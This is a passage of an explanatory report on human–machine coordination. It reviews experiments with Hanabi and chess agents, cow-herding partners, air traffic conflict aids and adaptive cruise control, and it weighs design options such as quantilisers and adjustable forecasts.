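| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The first two rows show that coordination can fail even when both partners are products of optimisation and neither is a satisficer. The third row shows that an agent can do well with unfamiliar machines and still do badly with people.

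Siu and colleagues tested whether people would prefer the best learned agent to the best rule-based one. The learned agent, Other-Play, uses a variant of self-play designed to prevent private conventions. The rule-based agent, SmartBot, has hand-written rules that include common human conventions. Twenty-nine adults played three games with each, without knowing which was which.

The researchers found no significant difference in score between games played with SmartBot and games played with Other-Play. But when asked at the end to compare the agents directly, participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and thought it the better player. The only exception was mental workload, which showed no clear difference, partly because some people had given up trying to cooperate with Other-Play. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

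Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. People can therefore trust one agent more even when they perform better with another. However, scores varied so much between games that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the agents.

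Experienced players rated Other-Play lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, as Klein's fire commanders did, and that an unpredictable partner makes this harder. They note in support that experience was significantly correlated with score only in SmartBot games. But the correlations, 0.25 for SmartBot games and 0.19 for Other-Play games, are too close to show that experience helped more with one than the other.

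*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people played with a selection of eight agents that ranged from random play to the best learned methods. Here too, the team's score only weakly predicted which agents people liked. The results also suggested that designers should keep agents from making moves that look irrational to a person, such as discarding a card the agent knows it could play.

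### Strong engines and weak chess players

Strong play can also be unhelpful to a weaker partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) paired strong chess engines with Maia, a program that imitates human players, usually in a version that plays like someone in about the bottom fifth of players on a popular chess site. Before each move, a coin toss decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult each other. In this setting, an otherwise excellent move may be bad if the weak partner has to follow it up and can't.

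The benchmark was Leela, a superhuman engine that learned by self-play. The researchers built three other partners. The first searched ahead using Maia's own judgements, the second calculated which moves would work best given who might move next, and the third was a version of Leela with further training in the coin-toss game. The table gives each one's share of the points, counting a draw as half a win:

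| Strong partner | Alone against Leela | With Maia, against Leela and another Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with Maia's judgements | 0.5% | 56.5% |
| Calculates for who might move next | 14% | 66.5% |
| Leela with further training | 12.5% | 55% |
| A second Maia | 0% | 7.5% |

All three new partners were much weaker than Leela at ordinary chess, but their teams beat Leela's. The last row shows that weakness alone did not help. In a second game, the strong partner chose which type of piece to move and Maia chose the move. The first of the new partners did best in this game, with 60%. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he chooses the piece for a weaker player, he often picks a worse move that suits that player better.

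Part of the advantage came from exploiting the other team's Maia. When Hamade and colleagues changed the most successful partner so that it only set traps for the opposing Maia, its team scored 62.5%. When they changed it so that it only helped its own Maia, the team scored 57%, which is a better guide to cooperation and still above half.

Compatibility with one partner may not extend to another. The same engine scored a median of 53.3% with imitations of 23 individual players, but only 44% with a weak program that played in a very different style. No people took part in these games. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes an experiment in which 21 club players played with Maia, but it had no stronger engine for comparison. We therefore don't know from these studies whether a person would win more often with a weaker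 but more compatible engine than with a stronger one.

### Herding cows with three kinds of partner

In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared a human rule of thumb directly with self-play. Sixty-two students each worked with one artificial partner to herd three, four or five virtual cows into a circle as quickly as possible. The cows stood still until a herder came within 10 metres, then moved away. All the partners used the same model of human movement and differed only in how they chose the next cow:

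- The rule-based agent, with 22 participants, favoured cows in roughly its own direction from the circle and left those nearer the person to her. If two cows were almost in line with the circle, it went to the farther one first and collected the nearer one on the way back. The researchers had derived the basic rule from people herding alone, whose order of targets it predicted in about 79% of trials with three cows.
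- The self-play agent, with 20 participants, learned with other agents of its own kind. Its rewards favoured penning cows quickly and not letting them escape.
- The third agent, also with 20 participants, had the same rewards but learned beside the rule-based agent.

Each participant completed 24 trials. The researchers treated the first six as practice and compared the other 18 with earlier recordings of pairs of people doing the same task. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how closely a herder's sequence of cows matched the sequences people had chosen. Another measured how much of the herder's path lay in areas where people had often walked.

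The rule-based agent behaved most like people. Its paths scored 0.069 higher for resemblance to human behaviour than those of the agent trained beside it, and 0.118 higher than those of the self-play agent. For the choice of cows, it scored higher than the self-play agent by about 0.02 with three or four cows and 0.06 with five. The agent trained beside it generally fell between the other two, although not every difference was statistically significant. The ranking is unsurprising, since the researchers had built the rule from human behaviour.

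The participants' own behaviour differed much less. Their paths, and their choices with three or four cows, were about equally typical whichever partner they had. With five cows, those working with the rule-based agent made more typical choices than those working with the agent trained beside it, by 0.052. People paired with the self-play agent did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, even though the researchers had expected them to make the least typical choices. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues suggest that people may have deferred to the third agent because it seemed capable, but they call this speculative.

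The study doesn't report how quickly the teams finished or how much participants trusted their partners. The researchers used completion time only to pick the best of the trained agents before the experiment. We therefore can't tell from the results which partner made the better team, although the paper concludes that learned agents can still support effective teamwork. A person could herd in her usual way and still lose time because her partner kept going for the same cow. Poor coordination may also matter little in this task, because two herders can often work on different cows without agreeing on a plan.

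### Who adapts, and at what cost

When a machine's behaviour is fixed, the person has to adapt. In the invented game, suppose she needs five rounds to learn the intricate plan. The team earns 2 points in each of those rounds instead of the 8 it would have earned with the rule, a loss of 30 points. After that, it earns 2 points a round more than it would with the rule, so it needs another 15 rounds to break even. Learning the machine's convention is therefore worthwhile only if they will work together for more than 20 rounds.

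A machine that switched to the rule after one mismatch would lose only 6 points, but the team would then stay at 8 a round and never reach 10. If both partners adapt at once, they may swap choices and earn 2 again, like two people who keep stepping the same way in a corridor. It helps if one of them leads. In Overcooked, the agent trained with an imitation of a human player sometimes held its course when carrying a plate and sometimes followed the person's route, whereas the self-play agents mostly left the person to adapt.

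Practice can help, but it doesn't always raise scores. In the 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, even though the partner had changed. Some of this improvement probably came from learning the game itself. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes Overcooked experiments in which pairs of people improved over repeated games, while the scores of people paired with an agent stayed flat. The people paired with an agent still changed how they worked, delivering a growing share of the dishes themselves. The agent could do most of the task alone, which may have hidden any benefit from their learning.

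Many experiments are too short to show whether people would eventually adjust. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used games of 2,400 steps, which lasted four minutes. It notes that many earlier Overcooked studies used 400 or 600 steps, which would take 40 or 60 seconds at the same speed.

What a person has learned about the machine may also stop applying when the developer retrains it. Separately trained Hanabi agents scored near zero when paired with each other, which shows that the same training method can produce incompatible conventions. A new version could therefore work as well with copies of itself as the old one did, and the person might still have to start again, much as the players in the earlier experiment had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

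### Partners the machine has never met

Recent work supports the idea that variety in training can replace some knowledge of people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a self-play agent in many different kitchens and found that it worked better with unfamiliar people. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues guessed in 2019. A convention that depends on using the top pot is of little use when the pots are in different places in each kitchen.

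Training in varied surroundings doesn't remove conventions altogether. Zhang and colleagues used a simple coordination game, like the invented one, in which two agents earn a reward only by standing on the same one of two goals. An agent that had trained by self-play with many goal positions did well with new positions but worse with a new partner. When the positions and the partner were both new, it earned about half as much as an agent that had also trained with a variety of partners.

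To make that second kind of agent for Overcooked, the researchers first trained several self-play agents in a wide range of kitchens and saved a copy of each at early, middle and late stages of training. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with all the saved agents and to predict what would happen next, which requires some anticipation of the partner's moves. The new agent had to cope with partners whose habits still conflicted. In the ring-shaped kitchen, for example, some tended to go clockwise and others counterclockwise.

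Seventy-three people then played a short game with this agent and with each of five others. They scored highest with the new agent, although it had never trained in the test kitchens and four of the others had. They also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was a skilled program, but finished filling another pot when its partner was less skilled, so that at least one soup would cook. Zhang and colleagues caution that the agent seems to track a partner's general skill more than their particular intentions. Each game lasted only 200 steps, so the experiment measured how well people and agents played together before either had much time to adapt.

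*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers usually rank agents by how well they work with simulated partners, but rarely check whether people would produce the same ranking. The paper describes a planned check with 100 participants. The Hanabi agents show why this check matters. In the 2025 tests with a pool of other programs, mostly learned ones, Other-Play averaged 16.4 points and SmartBot only 10.4, yet people had preferred SmartBot and scored about as well with it as with Other-Play.

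## Which designs reduce the mismatch, and what do they cost?

Designers can make a machine decide more like its users, leave more of the decision to them, or teach them how it works. People accept a machine more readily if it decides as they do, but such a machine tends to repeat their mistakes and is worse at catching them. There is better evidence for letting people adjust the machine's answer. In forecasting experiments, this made people more willing to use an algorithm and made their forecasts more accurate.

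The designs in the table mainly suit a machine whose advice is sound but differs from what its users would do. Other mismatches need different remedies. If the measure a machine optimises leaves out a real drawback of its choices, engineers should correct the measure, as researchers did with Alibaba's packing program. If a person and a machine must act together, it can help to train the machine with partners that behave like people.

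| Design | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build in experts' rules | Small trials that did not compare expert-like advice with optimised advice | Repeats experts' mistakes |
| Let the machine satisfice | Driving simulator experiments for one version, mathematical proof for another | Gives up some better options |
| Copy one person's style | Programs can learn a style, but results on acceptance are mixed | Needs consistent users |
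| Show the workable options | Little direct comparison with advice | Leaves the search to the person |
| Let people adjust the answer | Forecasting experiments | People can spoil a good answer |
| Train the users | Little evidence on performance | Takes time, and updates may undo it |

### Building in experts' rules

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, tried to base an aid called the Conflict Resolution Assistant (CORA) on the way controllers solve conflicts. Westin summarises the arguments for and against this approach that Barry Kirwan and Mary Flynn set out. The arguments in favour are that controllers should find the advice sensible and quickly see the reason for it, that the solutions have already worked in practice, and that controllers should find it easier to notice when the aid has gone wrong.

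An aid that only suggests what controllers already do may have no advantage, and it will make the same mistakes they do. Controllers may also disagree so much that no single strategy suits them all, and experts struggle to explain what they know.

This last argument is the most serious, and it weakens one of the arguments in favour. A controller notices a faulty aid when its advice looks wrong to her, so she won't notice the fault if the aid has inherited a mistake that she also makes.

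Like the method that learned from the supermarket managers' orders, a copy can be more consistent than the experts it imitates, though it keeps any bias they share. The argument that a copy has no advantage is therefore weaker.

CORA itself came to combine expert solutions with optimisation. Westin says that its first phase was to offer an ordered list of solutions based on the earlier responses of a group of controllers. Flynn and Kauppinen (2003), in *CORA*, describe a later stage that computed solutions. The program found the smallest turn, change of height and change of speed that an aircraft could fly, and used each to define a range of candidates. It then ranked the candidates on a quality index. The index could include extra distance, the spacing between aircraft, the number of instructions and any coordination with other controllers, but somebody still has to choose how much weight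 to give each one.

EUROCONTROL's *CORA Conflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) reports a trial with ten controllers, six of them still active, who had almost 19 years of experience on average. They compared three versions:

- In the user-driven version, the controller looked for her own solution and could ask for a list of suggestions.
- In the automatic version, the program showed its best solution and carried it out unless she rejected it in time.
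- In the collaborative version, the program prepared suggestions and told her they were available, but she decided whether to look at them.

Seven controllers preferred the collaborative version, three preferred the user-driven one, and none preferred the automatic one. If they had chosen at random, the chance of nobody picking the automatic version would have been (2/3)<sup>10</sup>, or about 2%. But their ratings of how well they and the program cooperated did not differ significantly between versions. EUROCONTROL suggested that controllers may have been unable to tell the versions apart, or may have had political reasons for their preferences. The timing of advice had a clearer effect on the ratings, and controllers preferred getting it 10 or 15 minutes before a conflict rather than 5.

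The trial compared ways of presenting advice, so it doesn't show whether controllers prefer expert-like solutions to optimised ones. Its results do suggest that controllers want to decide when to look at advice.

### A cruise control with the driver's limits

Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, applied satisficing to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed or a set distance behind the car in front. Their model of a driver has three skills: holding a speed, following another car and braking hard to avoid a collision. The driver does not keep searching for the best skill. She carries on with the current one for as long as it is good enough, which the model expresses as

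accuracy ≥ b × liability

Accuracy measures how well the current behaviour meets the driver's standard, and liability measures her exposure to harm. The number b sets how cautious she is, and the researchers estimated b from when people braked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver is travelling at 30 metres a second when another car cuts in 30 metres, or one second, ahead. If the other car is travelling at 28 metres a second, she is closing the gap by 2 metres a second and would hit it after 15 seconds. If it is travelling at 20 metres a second, she would hit it after three. Only the slower car forces her to brake hard at once. A cruise control that measured danger by distance alone would respond the same way in both cases, unlike the driver.

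Goodrich and Boer argue that the cruise control should reach its limits at the point where drivers would brake anyway. A driver can then use her ordinary sense of danger to tell when to take over. A system that could handle somewhat harder braking could make driving less safe, because she has no experience of where its limits lie and may wait to see whether it brakes hard enough. They also expected drivers to understand and prefer a system that slowed down and sped up the way people do.

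The researchers looked for drivers' thresholds in a simulator, where other cars cut in at random while cruise control was on. According to Westin, their experiments found that a system tuned to these thresholds improved trust and safety, and helped drivers notice the system's limits and take back control.

This is good evidence for matching a machine's limits to people's own thresholds when it hands control back to them. It is weaker evidence for designing a machine to use a worse plan, because a cruise control could still compute the smoothest way to follow a car within those limits. Matching also reproduces poor thresholds, so if most drivers brake too late, a system tuned to them will hand over too late as well.

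### Sampling from what people do

A machine that accepts any plan above a fixed score can still pick a strange and dangerous one, because the score may not account for the danger. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed a safeguard in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser starts with a list of actions that people might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the total probability, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

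Keeping only a fraction q of the probability means scaling up what remains by 1/q. If p(a) is the probability that a person takes action *a*, the quantiliser takes it with probability at most

p(a)/q

With q at one tenth, it therefore chooses an action that people take 1 time in 1,000 at most 1 time in 100.

The converging aircraft show how this works. Suppose (again with invented figures) that controllers choose among four plans:

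| Plan | Share of controllers who choose it | Extra flying |
|---|---|---|
| Turn A behind B | 60% | 5 miles |
| Turn B behind A | 30% | 4 miles |
| Turn both slightly | 9.9% | 3 miles |
| Turn A just in front of B | 0.1% | 2 miles |

An optimiser that minimises extra flying always sends A in front of B. With q at one tenth, the quantiliser keeps the last two plans, which together make up 10% of controllers' choices. It turns both aircraft 99% of the time and sends A in front 1% of the time. Other values of q give a different balance:

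| q | Chance of sending A in front | Average extra flying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates controllers) | 0.1% | 4.5 miles |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 4.0 miles |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.0 miles |
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.9 miles |
| 0.001 (same as the optimiser) | 100% | 2.0 miles |

If the top-ranked plan leaves only 5.1 miles of spacing and the forecast error is 1 mile, it breaks the 5-mile rule 46% of the time, as we calculated earlier. The optimiser picks this plan at every such conflict. With q at one tenth, the quantiliser picks it in one conflict in a hundred and still saves 1.5 miles on average compared with controllers. Reducing q to one hundredth saves hardly any more distance but makes the quantiliser ten times as likely to pick the dangerous plan.

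On average, the quantiliser's choices cause at most 1/q times as much harm as people's ordinary choices. This limit holds even for kinds of harm the designer never thought of. Taylor proved that no method that guarantees this limit for every possible kind of harm can score higher on the machine's measure.

A quantiliser protects only against actions that people rarely take. Suppose a tenth of controllers picked up the bad habit of turning both aircraft from the same instructor. A quantiliser with q set to one tenth would turn both aircraft almost every time, because the action scores well and is fairly common. If the action makes up 9.9% of controllers' choices, the bound allows the quantiliser to choose it ten times as often, or 99% of the time.

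The quantiliser also rarely uses good ideas that people rarely have. If forecasts were so accurate that sending A in front was perfectly safe, it would still do so only once in a hundred conflicts and waste about a mile in the rest. The guarantee weakens further if a machine samples afresh at every step. Suppose a harmful plan needs two actions in a row, each of which people choose with a probability of 1 in 1,000. People who choose each step independently would carry out the plan 1 time in a million, while the machine could do so 1 time in 10,000.

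An engineer would also have to estimate how often people take rare actions. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000 but the estimate were 1 in 1,000, the quantiliser could take the action 100 times as often as people do. And controllers may dislike an aid that gives different advice in identical cases.

### Learning one person's style

Experts' rules and quantilisers treat users as a group, although air traffic controllers disagree about how to solve the same conflict. A program can instead learn from one controller. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* (2018) reports that machine learning could identify operators' strategies from demonstrations and apply similar strategies to the demonstrated conflicts and to similar new ones. The paper does not establish whether people accept such advice more readily.

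Personalisation is worthwhile only if people are consistent over time and differ from each other, as Westin points out. The earlier experiments found that controllers were fairly consistent in their broad plans but not in the details. Suppose that each controller has a favourite between two plans and chooses it 70% of the time. An engineer watches her solve the conflict four times and copies the plan she used more often, tossing a coin if she used each twice. This identifies her favourite about 78% of the time, so the aid will match her next choice in

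0.78 × 0.70 + 0.22 × 0.30 = 61%

of cases. Watching her ten times would raise the figure to 66%, and even perfect knowledge of her habits could not raise it above 70%.

The alternative is to offer every controller the most popular plan. If 90% of them share the same favourite, this matches their choices 66% of the time, which is better than the personal aid based on four observations. If only 60% share it, the plan matches 54% of the time and the personal aid does better. This is the trade-off between bias and variance again, because the most popular plan ignores individual differences but does not depend on a few observations.

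Collecting more than the six attempts per conflict available in the MAHALO experiment would help, but a controller's habits may change in the meantime.

Personal aids can also make teamwork harder. Westin notes that controllers often work in pairs and hand over to each other, so their training makes their working styles more alike. If an aid reinforces one controller's habits, a colleague who takes over may find the traffic arranged in an unfamiliar way. Westin suggests that some workplaces, such as aircraft cockpits, may be better off if everyone works the same way.

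Matching the user only while an aid is new is also risky. If she trusts the aid only because its solutions match hers, she might stop trusting it when they start to differ.

### When advice interrupts a plan

An aid can follow experts' rules and still hinder them. *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support for Air Traffic Control* (IJtsma, Borst and colleagues, 2022) tested an aid that stepped in only when a person seemed to be making the traffic worse. For each conflict between two aircraft, the aid compared four solutions: turning either aircraft left or right. It gave each solution a penalty based on the size of the turn, the time until the aircraft passed each other, their spacing and speed, and any new conflicts. The researchers tuned the weights so that the solution with the lowest penalty usually followed controllers' best practice, such as turning the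 slower aircraft behind the faster one.

The aid recorded a mistake when a person's instruction created more conflicts than the best of the aid's four solutions would have. It started offering advice after one, two or three such mistakes, depending on the run, and stopped offering new advice after 30 seconds. Eighteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology took part, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers analysed the results of 16. Each person also did one run without the advice.

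The aid reduced the number of conflicts people created for themselves. When it gave advice after a single mistake, they created about eight per run, significantly fewer than without advice. A fully automatic run created three. Participants accepted about 85% of the advice. In the runs with advice after a single mistake, two aircraft came too close only once, after the participant had rejected the aid's solution.

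Participants reported more frustration when the aid stepped in sooner, although the researchers give no significance test for this. Mental demand fell slightly, so overall workload hardly changed. Participants also rated the aid slightly lower, but the difference was not significant.

Many participants complained that the advice interfered with their plans. Some had knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting courses and meant to turn one of them again later. The aid evaluated each instruction as if it were final, so it counted the first step of such a plan as a mistake. Its rules were right for a single conflict, but it had no information about what the person intended to do next. IJtsma and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with professional controllers, who probably plan further ahead.

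The participants created more conflicts without the aid, so we should not conclude that their plans were better. But an aid could avoid some of the frustration if people could tell it their next step, or if it waited until they asked for help.

### Showing the options

IJtsma and colleagues suggest giving people better information and leaving the decision to them. Ecological interface design aims to do this with displays that show what limits a person's actions. Westin compares a street map, which shows every way to a destination, with a navigation system that may suggest only the shortest route.

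For air traffic, the solution space diagram shows which headings and speeds would bring a selected aircraft too close to another. Seen from aircraft A, suppose that B is *d* miles away and both will keep flying straight. They will come within 5 miles if A's motion relative to B points less than an angle θ to either side of B, where

sin θ = 5/d

θ is about 6 degrees at 50 miles, 14 degrees at 20 miles and 30 degrees at 10 miles. The forbidden area therefore widens as the aircraft approach, and the controller can see that waiting leaves her fewer options. The diagram combines the forbidden areas for all nearby aircraft, and any heading and speed outside them will work.

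A controller can use the diagram to check her own plan without accepting or rejecting somebody else's. A satisficer can take the first heading that works, and an optimiser can look for the smallest turn. But she still has to do the search herself, and because the diagram shows one aircraft at a time, it is less help in finding the best combination of instructions for ten.

A sharp boundary has the same weakness as a plan that only just satisfies the rule, because a heading just outside the forbidden area looks as workable as one far from it. A designer could widen the area to allow for forecast error, but this would also hide some options that would have been safe.

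The display also affects which solutions people choose. Westin's trainees more often solved conflicts by changing speed, or speed and heading together, when they used the fuller version of the diagram. A display can make some solutions easier to find, and a person who stops at the first workable one will choose those more often.

The experiments described here provide little evidence that this design improves results. Everyone in Westin's simulations had some version of the diagram, with or without advice, so those simulations can't show how controllers would have done without the diagram. IJtsma and colleagues recommend displays of this kind but did not compare one with their aid.

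### Letting people adjust the answer

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a simpler remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018): letting people modify an algorithm's forecasts. In three studies, people made forecasts for money and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they were more accurate as a result. This held even when the researchers allowed only small changes, so people seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount.

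A tight limit also caps the damage a person can do. If she can move a forecast by at most *d* points, she can increase its error by at most *d*. Suppose the algorithm's average error is 10 points, hers is 15 and the limit is 3. Even if every change she makes is in the wrong direction, the average error will be at most 13, which is still better than she would do on her own.

The limit also caps how much she can contribute. If she knows something that should move a forecast by 20 points, a limit of 3 lets her make only a small part of that correction. The car-parts merchants improved on the software for products with growing sales, and limiting them to small changes would have reduced that gain too.

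Even a small change can be harmful when a measure has a threshold. A slight change of heading could reduce the space between two aircraft from 5.5 miles to 4.9, which is below the required minimum. It would be safer to limit the result than the size of the change, for example by letting the controller choose any heading that leaves at least 8 miles. Changing which aircraft turns is more than a small adjustment, so a controller who disagrees with that choice would need a second option from the aid.

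The controllers in Italy and Sweden could adjust the advised headings, but the MAHALO experiment had no comparison group that lacked this option. It is therefore still unknown whether adjustable advice improves results in air traffic control.

### Teaching people how the machine decides

Training changes the person instead of the machine. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, earlier research examined how drivers' understanding of driver assistance affects their trust and acceptance, but generally not how it affects their performance and safety. The foundation's project studied those effects in drivers who used adaptive cruise control in a simulator.

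Goodrich and Boer doubted that training would work for every driver, since drivers' backgrounds and skills vary so widely. Training is more promising for controllers, because there are far fewer of them and they already train for years.

Even so, people who know a machine's rules can still disagree with it. IJtsma and colleagues' participants learned the best practices behind the advice in eight training runs, but many still found that it interfered with their plans. The researchers suggest using the same aid in training, to show beginners which of their decisions created new conflicts. *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control* explores whether beginners will understand conflicts more deeply if the display shows the structure of the problem.

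A controller trained to solve conflicts as the machine does will disagree with it less, but she will also be less likely to notice its mistakes. If she is taught where it tends to fail, she can rely on it elsewhere. The players who worked with Marvin learned from experience where it tended to fail, and some of them had to learn this again after an update. Training therefore has to be repeated whenever the developer changes the machine. It takes less effort to tell people how often the machine is right, as Lu and Yin did.

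### Agreement that hides mistakes

The objection to all designs that make a machine more like its user is that they can increase acceptance without improving the advice. Westin acknowledges that a conforming aid can influence trust regardless of its performance, and says designers must consider the ethics of this. The same concern applies to the two-model adviser, which copies people's confident answers.

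Agreement also removes a warning. Suppose that a controller handles 1,000 conflicts and her plan is flawed in 20 of them. We can compare three imaginary aids, each wrong in 2% of cases:

- The first makes its mistakes independently of hers and picks at random among four equally good plans.
- The second copies her style and shares 16 of her 20 mistakes.
- The third checks her plan with an independent model, and disagrees only if the plan fails the check.

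| Aid | Disagreements with her | Flawed plans it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser | about 760 | about 20 |
| Copy of the controller | 8 | 4 |
| Independent check of her plan | about 39 | about 20 |

The copy is as accurate as the independent adviser, but it endorses 16 flawed plans that the adviser would have questioned. The objection is therefore strong wherever mistakes have serious consequences. But only about 1 in 38 of the independent adviser's disagreements points to a flawed plan, so she has good reason to stop paying attention to them. With the independent check, about half of the disagreements point to a flawed plan.

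The check removes harmless disagreements and keeps the useful ones. It works only if engineers build it from something other than the controller's past decisions. She also has to enter each plan before carrying it out, which takes time when she is busy. Because the check accepts any plan that passes, it would miss chances to save fuel. A designer could have it show an alternative to a passing plan only if the alternative saved more than, say, 2 miles.
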